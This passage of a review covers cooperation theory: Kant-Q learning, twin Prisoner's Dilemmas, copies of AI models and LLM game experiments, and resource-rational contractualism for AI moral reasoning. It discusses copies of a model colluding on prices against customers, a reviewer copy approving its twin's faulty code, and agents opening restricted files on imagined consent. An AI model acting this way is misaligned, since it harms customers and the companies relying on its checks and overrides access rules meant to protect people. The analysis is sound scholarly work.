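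They tested both kinds of exploration on a simplified version of the GovSim fishery, with a lake that grows in proportion to the number of agents. Each agent can request one of eight amounts, from 0 to 50 tons a month, and the best common request from a full lake is 10. The table shows averages from 12-month trials after a million training steps. Equality is 1 when all agents catch the same amount and lower otherwise.

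| Agents | Method | Months survived | Tons per agent | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12 | 120 | 1.00 |
| | Kant-Q, independent exploration | 5.4 | 50 | 0.95 |
| | Independent Q-learning | 1 | 20 | 0.90 |
| | Friend-Q | 1 | 20 | 0.90 |
| | Team reward, exploring 50% of the time | 12 | 2 | 0.84 |
| | Team reward, exploring 10% of the time | 12 | 113 | 0.70 |
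| **200** | Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12 | 120 | 1.00 |
| | Kant-Q, independent exploration | 1 | 20 | 0.61 |
| | Independent Q-learning | 1 | 20 | 0.87 |
| | Team reward, exploring 50% of the time | 5.4 | 48 | 0.59 |
| | Team reward, exploring 10% of the time | 1 | 20 | 0.74 |

With shared exploration, Kant-Q matches the exact solution for both group sizes. Without it, 200 Kant-Q agents empty the lake in the first month, as independent Q-learners do. Five agents with a team reward come close to the best total catch but divide it unevenly, because the reward depends only on that total. Friend-Q needs an entry for every combination of actions, or 32,768 per state for five agents, so Bharadwaj and colleagues did not run it with 200. Kant-Q needs eight entries per state for any number of agents.

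The comparison favours Kant-Q in one respect, because only its agents share exploration. When the agents act alike in every round, the match signal never blocks an update, so Kant-Q makes exactly the same updates as an ordinary Q-learner. Independent Q-learners with shared exploration would therefore also catch 120 tons each. The fishery result is strong evidence for training agents only on rounds in which they act alike, but it does not show that the match signal adds anything.

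The signal would matter if the agents kept learning and exploring separately after training. An ordinary Q-learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma would then learn that defecting against a cooperator yields a reward of 5, and cooperation would break down. A Kant-Q agent would ignore a round in which one agent defects and the other cooperates.

### What the table leaves out

Kant-Q requires a symmetric game. Roemer's multiplicative and additive versions of Kantian equilibrium could extend it to unequal players, but they assume that actions vary continuously, and Kant-Q's table can store only a limited number of actions.

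The agents must also describe the state in the same way. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Bharadwaj and colleagues use states such as "player 1 cooperated and player 2 defected". If both players follow tit-for-tat, copying the other's last move, player 1 defects in that state and player 2 cooperates. They take different actions under the same policy, so Kant-Q can never learn the policy's value. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe universalizing policies instead of actions as the main open problem.

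For the same reason, Kant-Q cannot learn to randomize or divide up roles. In the taxi game, it would consider only both taxis going home or both going to work, and value each at 1. It would miss the coin toss, which earns 1.5, and the division of labour, which earns 2. Because the two common actions tie, the taxis might serve different groups, but only by accident.

Finally, Kant-Q has no defence against a defector. An agent that faces one never experiences mutual cooperation, so its entry for cooperating keeps its earlier value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, the entries start between 0 and 1. A new agent would learn to defect against a constant defector, because a single round of mutual defection raises its entry for defecting to at least 1. An agent that had already trained with another Kantian agent would start with 30 for cooperating and 28 for defecting. Further rounds of mutual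 defection would leave the entry for defecting at 28, so the agent would keep cooperating without getting cooperation in return.

Other learning methods respond to defectors. Piche and colleagues trained language models with Advantage Alignment, which makes an agent more helpful to its partner when recent rounds have gone well for the agent and less helpful when they have gone badly. These agents cooperated with one another and resisted exploitation by greedy ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest having Kant-Q test whether other agents are Kantian and play a best response when they are not.

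## When the other players are copies of the same AI model

Hofstadter had to argue that rational strangers would reach the same answer, and Roemer's Kantian players have to trust one another to reason alike. Two runs of one deterministic program produce the same output if they receive the same input, so "whatever I choose, the other chooses" is true of them without any such argument or trust. Bharadwaj and colleagues add that copies of an AI system naturally meet in symmetric games, where the Kantian question is easiest to answer.

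Philosophers call the simplest case the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs from the first section, two exact copies either both cooperate and get 3 each, or both defect and get 1 each. The dominance argument for defecting still applies because neither copy can influence the other, so the case for cooperating isn't obvious.

### What three decision theories recommend

Under causal decision theory, an agent evaluates an action by what it would cause, so it accepts the dominance argument and defects. A copy that reasons this way can predict that its twin will defect too. It expects to get 1 and believes it would have got 0 by cooperating. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes defection as the prescription of classical game theory, which rests on the same causal foundation.

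Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected payoff, given that one takes it. A copy that cooperates can infer that its twin does too, which gives it a payoff of 3. If it defected, it would infer that its twin had also defected and expect only 1, so it cooperates.

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, treats a choice as the output of a computation that may be running in several places. The agent asks which output would be best, given that every run will produce it. Both copies run the same computation, so this theory also recommends cooperating.

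Evidential and functional decision theory can disagree about agents that are similar but not copies. Suppose two models from different companies have made the same choice in 90% of past dilemmas, whether they cooperated or defected. Under evidential decision theory, that record may be enough to justify cooperating. Under functional decision theory, it also matters why the models agree. If both work through the same argument, its conclusion settles both choices. But if they agree only because both tend to pick whichever option comes first, one model's reasoning about cooperation has no bearing on what the other does.

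A designer who writes the program for both copies can largely avoid this dispute. The designer's decision causes both copies' actions, so even causal decision theory recommends a program that cooperates with its twin. But a designer who relies on ordinary reinforcement learning may get a program that doesn't cooperate. Bharadwaj and colleagues liken standard Q-learners to causal decision theorists because these learners treat the other agents as a fixed part of the environment.

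### How similar is similar enough?

Suppose the other agent matches a copy's choice only with probability p. Under evidential reasoning, as discussed earlier, cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

That threshold assumes that an agent that fails to match does the opposite. If it defects instead, defecting always yields 1 and cooperating yields 3p on average, so cooperating is better when p is above 1/3. Being told that another agent is "50% similar" therefore isn't enough to decide whether to cooperate without knowing what it does when it fails to match.

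*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) makes a third assumption. In its "similarity equilibrium", all players start with the same strategy, and each considers switching to another. A player who switches expects each of the other players to make the same switch with probability b and otherwise to keep the original strategy. When b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy. When b is 1, it is a simple Kantian equilibrium.

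For two players, the condition is the same as the one for an equilibrium between two homo moralis players, with b in place of the degree of morality κ. The earlier results for the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore also apply here. Cooperating with certainty is an equilibrium if b is at least 2/3, and defecting with certainty is one if b is at most 1/4. The motives differ, however, because a homo moralis may turn down a payoff of 5 that it could get, whereas a player who relies on similarity doubts that it can get the 5.

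Two models can agree often without having a high b. If each independently cooperates 97% of the time, they agree about 94% of the time, but if one switched to defecting, the other would still cooperate 97% of the time. A useful measure of similarity has to capture whether the models' choices change together.

Larger groups need closer similarity to guarantee a payoff near the best common payoff. Kundu and colleagues prove that a player's payoff in a similarity equilibrium falls short of the best common payoff by at most 1 − b^(n−1) times the range of possible payoffs, where n is the number of players. When b is 95%, the shortfall is at most 5% of the range for two players and about 37% for ten.

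### What makes copies diverge

Kundu and colleagues point out that two language-model agents are exact copies only if they share the same model, stored at the same numerical precision, and the same surrounding software and instructions. Even then, their choices can differ because language models usually pick their words partly at random. If a model cooperates half the time, two runs of it match only half the time, and knowing what one run chose doesn't help predict what the other will choose.

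The copies still cooperate with the same probability, so they can universalize that probability instead of a single act. With these payoffs, the best common policy is to cooperate every time, and copies that adopt it no longer act differently by chance.

Universalization is harder to apply when the copies have different prompts. Suppose a third of all copies have instructions that make them defect, and no copy can tell which kind its partner is. Universal cooperation is then impossible, but the remaining copies can still ask which policy would be best if every copy with ordinary instructions followed it. If they all cooperate, they get 3 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2, compared with 1 if they all defect. Cooperating is therefore the better policy for them, although it lets the defecting copies exploit them and average about 3.7.

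Copies that follow the same policy may also act differently if their histories differ, like the tit-for-tat players in the previous section. A policy can account for this by specifying a response to every history, but a copy needs some idea of what the other has seen to evaluate that policy.

Copies in different roles, such as a buyer and a seller, cannot perform the same act, but they can follow the same policy if it specifies what to do in each role. The two taxis in the previous section would earn 2 instead of 1.5 if their common policy sent taxi 1 to the workers and taxi 2 to the people heading home. Each taxi would only need an input identifying it as taxi 1 or taxi 2.

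Such a policy can still be unfair. In the unequal contribution game, the rule with the best average payoff leaves player 1 with a loss. A copy that might have been in either role may accept this loss, but a user whose agent is always player 1 has little reason to.

Copies of a model may reason identically on behalf of users with opposed interests. If both copies cooperate, each user gets 3 instead of the 1 they would get if both defected. But if user 1 can instruct an agent to defect while user 2's agent keeps cooperating, user 1 gets 5. Universalizing a policy inside the model cannot prevent this, so the developer would have to stop users from overriding the policy, or the agents would have to detect overrides.

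Later versions of a model may reason differently from earlier ones. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences between generations of models as well as between providers. A common policy helps only if both versions would adopt it, and an agent cannot infer that from a shared brand name.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with at least 32 billion parameters always cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma with copies of themselves and with one another. But when any of them played a model with 8 billion parameters, which usually defects, both defected. In another game, the outcome depended on which seat a model occupied, not on which model it was. But the favoured option was also listed first, so the models may simply have preferred the first label.

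### Programs that check each other

When two people each choose a program to act for them, they face the same dilemma in that choice, because each would like their own program to defect while the other's cooperates. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied what happens if each program can read the other's code before acting. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both people submit this program, each gets 3. If one of them submits a different program, the other's program defects, and whoever submitted the different one gets at most 1.

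Neither person can gain by changing programs, so this is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. It requires neither morality nor evidential reasoning. But the program is brittle, because it would defect against a copy of itself with one extra space in the code.

Researchers have looked for more tolerant programs, including ones that cooperate if they can prove that the other will. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) belongs to a line of work on programs that simulate each other. One such program cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability, say 1%. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies the result. When two of these programs play each other, the 1% chance guarantees that the chain of simulations eventually ends in cooperation, so both always cooperate.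 Against a program that always defects, the simulating program cooperates only 1% of the time.

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note that agents can rarely read each other's full code. In their model, each program receives only a number for how different the two programs are. In one example, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each person chooses a threshold, and their program cooperates if the reported difference is at or below it. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

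If both choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers the threshold to 0.9 so that its program defects more often. The gap is now 0.1, so player 1's program cooperates 80% of the time and player 2's cooperates 90% of the time. Player 1's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9, because it loses more from player 2's defections than it gains from its own.

The same measure would fail with the payoffs from the first section, where defecting on a cooperator is more tempting. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 would raise player 1's payoff to 3.08. A measure three times as sensitive to the gap would restore cooperation, because the same change would reduce the payoff to 2.78. So how well similarity supports cooperation depends on how precisely the agents can detect a small difference.

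Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what that player could guarantee against a hostile opponent, including quite lopsided outcomes. For a class of symmetric games, they also show that if the measure treats both players alike and is smallest for exact copies, the best equilibria give both players the same payoff.

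They then tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way in a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −5. Networks that only learned to respond to each other ended up defecting in all 26 runs. In another 28 runs, the networks first practised against copies of themselves and against random opponents. They cooperated almost fully after this practice but partly unlearned it when they then trained against each other. Of these 28 runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77.

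### Telling language models that they face themselves

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of language models play a 20-round public goods game. In each round, a model received 10 points and chose how many to contribute, and each point contributed returned 0.8 points to each player. The researchers told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and told others, by name, that their opponent was the same model as themselves. The second statement was false in the first two studies, where GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3.

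The table shows how much each model's average contribution changed when the prompt named the model itself as the opponent. Both players had instructions to prioritize either collective welfare or their own payoff. In the second study, the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasoning, and stopped repeating the opponent's name every round.

| Model | Collective, study 1 | Selfish, study 1 | Collective, study 2 | Selfish, study 2 |
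|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| **Qwen3** | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

Superrational reasoning could explain why selfish models gave more in the first study. If both players act alike, each earns 16 points a round by contributing everything and 10 by contributing nothing. But it can't explain why models with collective instructions gave less, since contributing everything is best for the group whoever the partner is. Most of the effects also shrank or reversed with the new wording.

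Some models may not have understood that they were supposed to be playing against themselves. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told that its opponent was Claude Sonnet 4, it once took this to mean another AI that might have different strategic considerations. Models also rarely mentioned playing against themselves in their reasoning. In a third study, four actual copies of a model played together. Telling them the other players' name raised contributions by up to 2.5 points for Sonnet 4 with collective instructions and for Qwen3 with selfish instructions. It lowered contributions for Llama 4 with selfish instructions and made no significant difference for GPT-4o.

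Telling a model that the other player reasons as it does is a more direct test than naming the other player. Za, Panos and Čuhel's *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched theirs as with a copy whose choices did. The models' apparent loyalty to themselves came from expecting the other player to make the same choice.

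Kundu and colleagues told nine models that the other agent's decision-making was from 0% to 100% similar to their own, in steps of 10%, and that each agent was trying to maximize its own points. Each agent got 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. Six of the models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often because it treated the other agent as a separate decision-maker that it could not affect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never above 90%, and the older GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout.

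With these payoffs, cooperation becomes a similarity equilibrium at 50%, whereas an agent that expects a non-matching partner to do the opposite needs 75% to cooperate. Most of the models' switching points lie between the two. Kundu and colleagues then increased what a cooperator gives the other player by 3 points in one version and by 7 in another, which lowers the equilibrium threshold from 50% to 20% and about 11%, respectively. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 then reached almost full cooperation at between 10% and 30%. The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff and seldom the group's, so they appear to have cooperated out of self-interest.

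The models were much worse at judging whether a similarity score meant anything. When the researchers told them the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

Models also overestimated how similar they were. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, different models often gave different answers. When the similarity score measured this agreement directly, the models almost always defected and earned 1.02 on average. When they judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and explanations, they gave high scores, cooperated more and earned 1.62. But an agent could exploit them by writing similar-sounding explanations and then defecting.

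Agents may not need a score. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that language-model agents that plan ahead consistently settle on cooperation in simple social dilemmas. They attribute this to agents inferring from a partner's behaviour that it is similar to them, then treating their own decision to cooperate as evidence that the partner will cooperate too.

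This kind of reasoning may become more common as models improve. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. But a model's attitude to a theory is weaker evidence than its choices, and most of the models they tested themselves were small or inexpensive.

### Who counts as "everyone"

Cooperation among copies can harm everybody else. In one of Kundu and colleagues' games, two sellers each set a price from 2 to 5. If they choose the same price, each earns that amount. If they choose different prices, both sell at the lower one, but the cheaper seller earns 2 more than that price and the other earns 2 less. Sellers who keep undercutting each other end up at 2. If their similarity is above 2/3, the only similarity equilibrium is for both to charge 5. Two copies that choose a price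 by considering what would happen if both chose it would therefore charge customers 5 instead of 2.

The same could happen inside a company. Suppose one copy of a model writes software, another copy checks it, and both are rewarded when the work passes. Both would gain from a shared policy of approving each other's work, but the company would be left with the faults. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties, and that agents that think alike can fail together, for example in financial markets.

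"Everyone" can mean two things here, those whose actions change together or those whose payoffs count. If two sellers use agents running the same model, it may be accurate to suppose that only those two agents will act alike, but that doesn't mean only the sellers' profits matter. The participants in the tour-boat study made this distinction when they took the fishermen's losses into account.

In the sellers' game, raising the price from 2 to 5 only moves money from customers to sellers, so counting both sides equally removes the reason to do it. In the earlier cartel example, where the customers lost more than the firms gained, counting both sides equally gives the copies a reason to compete. The fine-tuned moral agents in the pricing experiment charged less than the selfish ones, but their training objective counted only the players' payoffs. A designer who wants copies to protect customers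 must include the customers' losses in the payoffs that the copies universalize over.

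## Resource-rational contractualism as a design for AI moral reasoning

The copies that raised their price from 2 to 5 considered only what the two sellers would want. They could instead have asked what everyone affected would agree to, and the customers would not have agreed to pay more for nothing in return. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024) based a theory of moral thinking on this contractualist idea. They propose that the ideal answer to a moral question is what the parties would agree to if they could negotiate. Because negotiating takes time and effort, people usually approximate this answer with quicker, easier methods such as universalization. Some of the same researchers have since proposed that AI systems should reason this way.

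### What the parties would agree to

To make "what they would agree to" precise, Levine, Chater and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, separately from Nash equilibrium. It is the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what each would get if the talks failed.

In one of their examples, two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person gains nothing and so has no reason to agree. The product of the gains is largest when each person gets five tokens, which gives the first person $5 and the second $10, for a total of $15.

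In the symmetric contribution game, both players give 2 under this solution, as in the simple Kantian equilibrium. In the unequal version, a unit is worth 1 to player 1 and 4 to player 2. If failed talks leave the players at the Nash equilibrium, they would agree that player 1 contributes about 2.6 and player 2 about 6.5.

| Outcome | Player 1's gain over Nash | Player 2's gain over Nash | Product |
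|---|---|---|---|
| **Multiplicative Kantian** | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| **Additive Kantian** | 3.5 | −4 | −14 |
| **Largest total** | −7 | 15.5 | −108.5 |
| **Nash bargaining** | 1.26 | 3.17 | 4 |

Only the bargaining solution makes both players better off. Unlike Grillo's equal gains, it also does not depend on comparing their payoffs, because multiplying all of one player's payoffs by ten would multiply every product of the players' gains by ten and leave the best agreement the same. However, the solution requires knowing both players' payoffs, and it gives neither player a selfish reason to comply. Bargaining theory assumes that neither party can back out of an agreement alone, which is not true when the agreement is only imagined.

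### Two ways to save effort

Levine, Chater and colleagues describe two ways to make negotiation take less time and effort. People can change the process, by imagining how a negotiation would go or reusing the result of an earlier one. They can also change the content, by settling many cases at once instead of only the case at hand, for example by agreeing on how much weight each person's welfare should get or on a rule about how to act. Combining the two gives nine methods.

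| What the agreement covers | Actually negotiate | Imagine negotiating | Reuse an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **This case only** | Talks between the parties | Virtual bargaining | Precedent |
| **How much each person's welfare counts** | A health agency's debate over priorities | Asking whether others would feel valued enough | Established weights |
| **How to act in cases of this kind** | A legislature's debate | Universalization | A fixed rule |

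Effort and accuracy both generally fall from the top left to the bottom right. Applying a fixed rule such as "don't take other people's food" takes almost no thought, but the rule can give the wrong answer in a case its makers did not foresee.

Virtual bargaining means simulating the agreement that the affected parties would reach if they could negotiate. Someone who wants a granola bar from a colleague's desk may consider whether the colleague would say yes. Doctors use similar reasoning when they treat an unconscious patient who would presumably consent. Levine, Chater and colleagues describe an experiment about a person who can earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour can't be contacted. Participants found this acceptable if the neighbour's share of the money would be large enough to win their agreement. Virtual bargaining explained these judgments better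 than a rule against damaging property or a calculation of total welfare did.

The theory predicts that people will put more effort into a moral decision when the situation is unusual, because old rules are less likely to fit, and when the stakes are high, because mistakes have worse consequences. People may also question a rule when they expect to do better by renegotiating it. For example, a colleague in a strong bargaining position might want to negotiate for a vacant office that a seniority rule would give to someone else.

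Because rules stand in for agreements, people can also infer a rule's purpose from its content. Suppose a village lets everyone draw freely from a nearby well but limits everyone who isn't sick or pregnant to one bucket a week from a distant one. A visitor could infer that the distant well's water is scarcer and probably cleaner. Someone who understands a rule's purpose can also recognize reasonable exceptions to the rule.

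### What universalization assumes about the bargain

In resource-rational contractualism, universalization is a simplified negotiation over a rule. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, write that this simplification assumes that everyone will follow the rule and that the bargainers will accept or reject it by a standard fixed in advance, such as whether it raises total welfare.

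The first assumption fails among free-riders. Real negotiators could make their promises conditional on others' promises, but a player who just asks "What if everyone did that?" gives 2 to a partner who gives 1.

The second fails when people rank the policies differently. In the unequal contribution game, no common contribution is best for both players, but negotiators can agree that each player will contribute a different amount. They can also propose arrangements that nobody has tested, such as drawing lots to decide who may use the fishing hook.

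Universalization has an advantage in threshold problems. One person's use of the hook affects nobody else, so there is nobody to bargain with unless we consider everyone who would like to use it.

### Choosing a method by its costs

Levine, Franklin and colleagues, who first posted their proposal in June 2025, want AI systems to choose among these methods case by case. They define the mutual benefit of an arrangement x as the product of the gains it brings to the N people affected,

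Δu_1(x) × Δu_2(x) × … × Δu_N(x),

where each gain is relative to what that person would get without cooperation. An ideal agent would find the arrangement with the largest product. A real agent chooses a method m, which leads it to an arrangement x_m at a cost C. It should pick the method with the highest value of

E[Δu_1(x_m) × … × Δu_N(x_m) − C(m, x_m)].

The E stands for an expected value, because the agent is uncertain about what people want. The cost can include computing, storing rules and asking people questions.

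Suppose an AI agent allocates a laboratory instrument between two research teams. A standing rule gives them alternate days, which is worth s to each team. Simulating a negotiation would reveal that one team needs only mornings and the other only afternoons, so each could gain 2s. Applying the rule takes 1 unit of effort, and simulating the negotiation takes 13.

| Stakes (s) | Rule: s² − 1 | Simulated negotiation: 4s² − 13 |
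|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | −9 |
| **2** | 3 | 3 |
| **3** | 8 | 23 |

The rule is better when s is below 2, and the simulation is better when s is above 2. If the simulation finds the better schedule only half the time and otherwise returns to alternate days, it is worth running only when s is above about 2.8. If the teams' needs are ordinary and alternate days already suit them best, the simulation is never worth running.

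Unlike the Nash bargaining solution, the formula can favor a different method when only the units of one person's gains change. Recording the first team's gains in units a tenth of the size multiplies each product by ten but leaves the costs the same. At s = 1, the rule then scores 9 and the simulation 27, so the agent would switch methods. Subtracting each person's share of the cost from their own gain before multiplying would avoid this. The formula also needs a condition that nobody loses, because two losses of 3 multiply to the same 9 as two gains of 3.

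Levine, Franklin and colleagues present the formula as one way to express their idea. To use it, an agent would have to estimate how much a simulated negotiation would improve the outcome before running one. This estimate also takes effort, and the agent may get it wrong in the unusual cases where the negotiation would help most.

### Four prompts

Their experiment replaces the formula with instructions in a prompt. They developed the prompts on 130 stories in which a stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to a vacationing neighbour's property. In the easy stories, the damage is large and the reward small, such as ten cents for pouring concrete down the drains. In the hard ones, Hank could get $1 million for replacing one flower with a plastic one. The stories follow earlier work on human judgment, including *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (2024),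 which tests whether people move from rules to virtual bargaining as the stakes rise.

The main test used 120 easy and 120 hard cases about AI agents. In one hard case, an AI research assistant needs a single data point for a $1 million grant application from its director's research group. The data point is in the restricted folder of a collaborator who can't be reached. The assistant's rules forbid opening the file, but a mistake in the folder's settings makes it readable. In the matching easy case, the assistant is looking for a date for a footnote. Getting it from the folder would save the director about 15 minutes, but the folder holds confidential genetic data about patients.

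Levine, Franklin and colleagues labelled every case themselves. The correct answer was always to break the rule in the hard cases and to keep it in the easy ones. They gave four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) one of four prompts:

- The minimal prompt asked only for a yes or a no.
- The rule-based prompt told the model to find the most obvious rules that applied and follow them.
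- The virtual bargaining prompt told it to list the people involved, simulate their negotiation and adopt the result.
- The resource-rational prompt told it to follow a rule if the case was standard or the stakes were low, and to simulate a negotiation if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate.

They measured effort by the number of tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces.

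| Prompt | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimal** | Nearly perfect | Fairly good | Very few |
| **Rule-based** | Nearly perfect | Low | Few |
| **Virtual bargaining** | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Most |
| **Resource-rational** | Nearly perfect | Between rules and bargaining | Few on easy cases, more on hard ones |

The resource-rational prompt helped most with o4-mini, the smallest model. Larger models may already detect when a rule does not fit, so the minimal prompt is an important comparison. With it, models were reasonably accurate and used very little computation, which leaves less room for the more elaborate prompts to improve on it.

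In one of the hard cases, DeepSeek R1's answer depended on the prompt. A project assistant could save a product launch by retrieving a work email from the private archive of Chloe, a team member who is away. Chloe would then share in a $1.2 million bonus pool and keep her job for two more years. DeepSeek R1 refused to retrieve the email under the minimal and rule-based prompts. Under the other two, it reasoned that Chloe would consent and answered yes, which matched the label.

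### What the score measures

"Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with a contractualist's answer. The virtual bargaining prompt instructed the models to treat the bargainers' decision as the moral answer and to ignore rights and virtue, and the labels were based on the same standard. A nearly perfect score therefore shows that the models could follow the procedure. Testing whether the procedure gives morally better answers would require judgments from people who do not already accept the theory.

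A much simpler method that only weighs total benefit against total harm would also get every case right, because the hard cases combine a small harm with a large benefit and the easy cases do the reverse. A test that separates the theories would need cases in which breaking the rule produces a large total gain but leaves the person the rule protects worse off. The blue house experiment tested people this way by varying how much the neighbour received.

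Some of the hard cases may not meet the contractualist standard. The neighbour would presumably accept a plastic flower in return for part of the $1 million, but nothing in the story requires Hank to pay. If he keeps it all, he gains and the neighbour loses, so the product of their gains is negative. Similarly, the other story doesn't indicate that Dr. Chen would benefit from the grant.

An agent that can justify opening a restricted file by imagining the owner's consent poses a security risk. Access rules are there partly to protect people when others misjudge what they would agree to. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, cite research showing that negotiators overestimate how fair their own positions are and how far others will agree with them. They expect the same bias to distort imagined negotiations. An AI assistant working for one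 party might have this bias too, especially if its training rewards completing that party's tasks.

Universalization is a check that the experiment left out. The bargaining prompt instructed models to assume that their answer would not necessarily set a precedent. But if thousands of copies of an assistant work in different offices, each answer is effectively a policy. Chloe might be happy for an assistant to open her archive this once, yet object if every assistant searched private archives whenever it expected the owner to agree. The resource-rational prompt offered only rules and virtual bargaining, so the experiment does not test whether a model would universalize when it should.

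Levine, Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that the cases cover a narrow range of moral conflicts and may not represent what AI agents will encounter. They also want more evidence that the extra tokens cause the improvement in answers. Besides efficiency, they argue that an AI system that understands rules as stand-ins for agreements could apply them more sensibly. For example, a self-driving car carrying doctors to an accident could recognize that a sign reading "emergency vehicles only" was not meant to stop it. A town could allow a loud party after its 10 p.m. noise limit if every affected neighbour had consented.

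### Who is in the bargain, and on what terms

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the psychological theory in June 2026, along with a reply. Several concern people and animals who have little or nothing to bargain with. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argues that the theory cannot easily explain why people think they have duties to animals and to people not yet born.

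Adding animals to the formula does not solve the problem. If a designer includes a cow as a party, the cow has a veto, because the product of the parties' gains is negative for any arrangement that makes the cow slightly worse off and everyone else better off. If the designer leaves the cow out, its suffering counts for nothing unless one of the other parties cares about it. Choosing whom to include therefore settles much of the moral question before bargaining begins.

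The original article raised this difficulty and suggested partial answers. People may extend habits from one relationship to another, as when a shopkeeper treats a passing tourist as courteously as a regular customer. They may also want a reputation for kindness, or reason about what they would accept if they did not know their own position. These suggestions may explain why people care about those who cannot bargain, but not how much an AI system should care about them.

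Unequal bargaining power is a problem even when everyone affected takes part in the bargaining. Suppose an employer and a worker can produce $100 together. Without an agreement, the employer could make $40 by hiring someone else and the worker would get nothing. The Nash bargaining solution gives the employer $70 and the worker $30, because it evenly splits only the $60 they gain by agreeing. If the worker also had an alternative worth $40, each would get $50. Levine, Chater and colleagues concede that, under the theory, there is nothing wrong with a desperate worker's bad deal, although many people think there is.

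Mullen and Bauman reply that a full theory of moral thinking must also address whether the existing distribution of resources and power is just. They add that when a procedure is fair and gives people a voice, they often accept an outcome they would otherwise reject. Even if a simulated negotiation predicts what Chloe would say, it does not give her a voice. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar argue in *The missing moral content in contractarian models* that strategic self-interest cannot explain moral judgments in unequal interactions without separate principles of fairness.

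Universalization may help here. Levine, Chater and colleagues suggest that people have more reason to choose equal treatment when they negotiate a rule for a whole society, in which they will sometimes be strong and sometimes weak, than when they bargain over a single case. This works best when people's positions change. An employer who expects to remain one could still prefer a rule that favours employers, unless the theory requires negotiators to ignore which side they are on.

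In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin propose a version of contractualism for AI that centres on impartial deliberation. Both also co-authored the resource-rational proposal for AI, so some of its own supporters share the doubts about bargaining power. An AI system that multiplied each party's gains over the existing starting points would carry the inequalities in those starting points into its decisions, while an impartial system would first have to judge whether the starting points were fair.

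### Reliable partners and rival theories

Kuhlmeier and Dunfield, in *The third axis*, accept much of the theory but argue that it starts too late, because people need to find reliable partners before they work out terms. An AI agent that simulates a fair agreement with an unreliable partner and then does its own part can be exploited, as Kantian players were by free-riders.

Other commentators doubt that agreement is the ideal that people's shortcuts approximate. Lieder, Cheung and Maier point out in *What is Morality for?* that other moral theories can also be combined with the idea of saving effort. A consequentialist, for example, could regard rules as low-effort ways of producing good outcomes. Lloyd similarly objects that the original article exaggerates how many moral judgments rival theories cannot explain. The evidence that people switch between rules and more careful thought therefore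 does not by itself favour contractualism. Cases like the blue house, where the theories imply different judgments, provide better evidence.

*The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that computing capacity alone does not determine which moral process people use. This objection matters less for resource-rational contractualism as a design for AI than as a description of people, because a designer can decide how an AI system should choose among moral processes.

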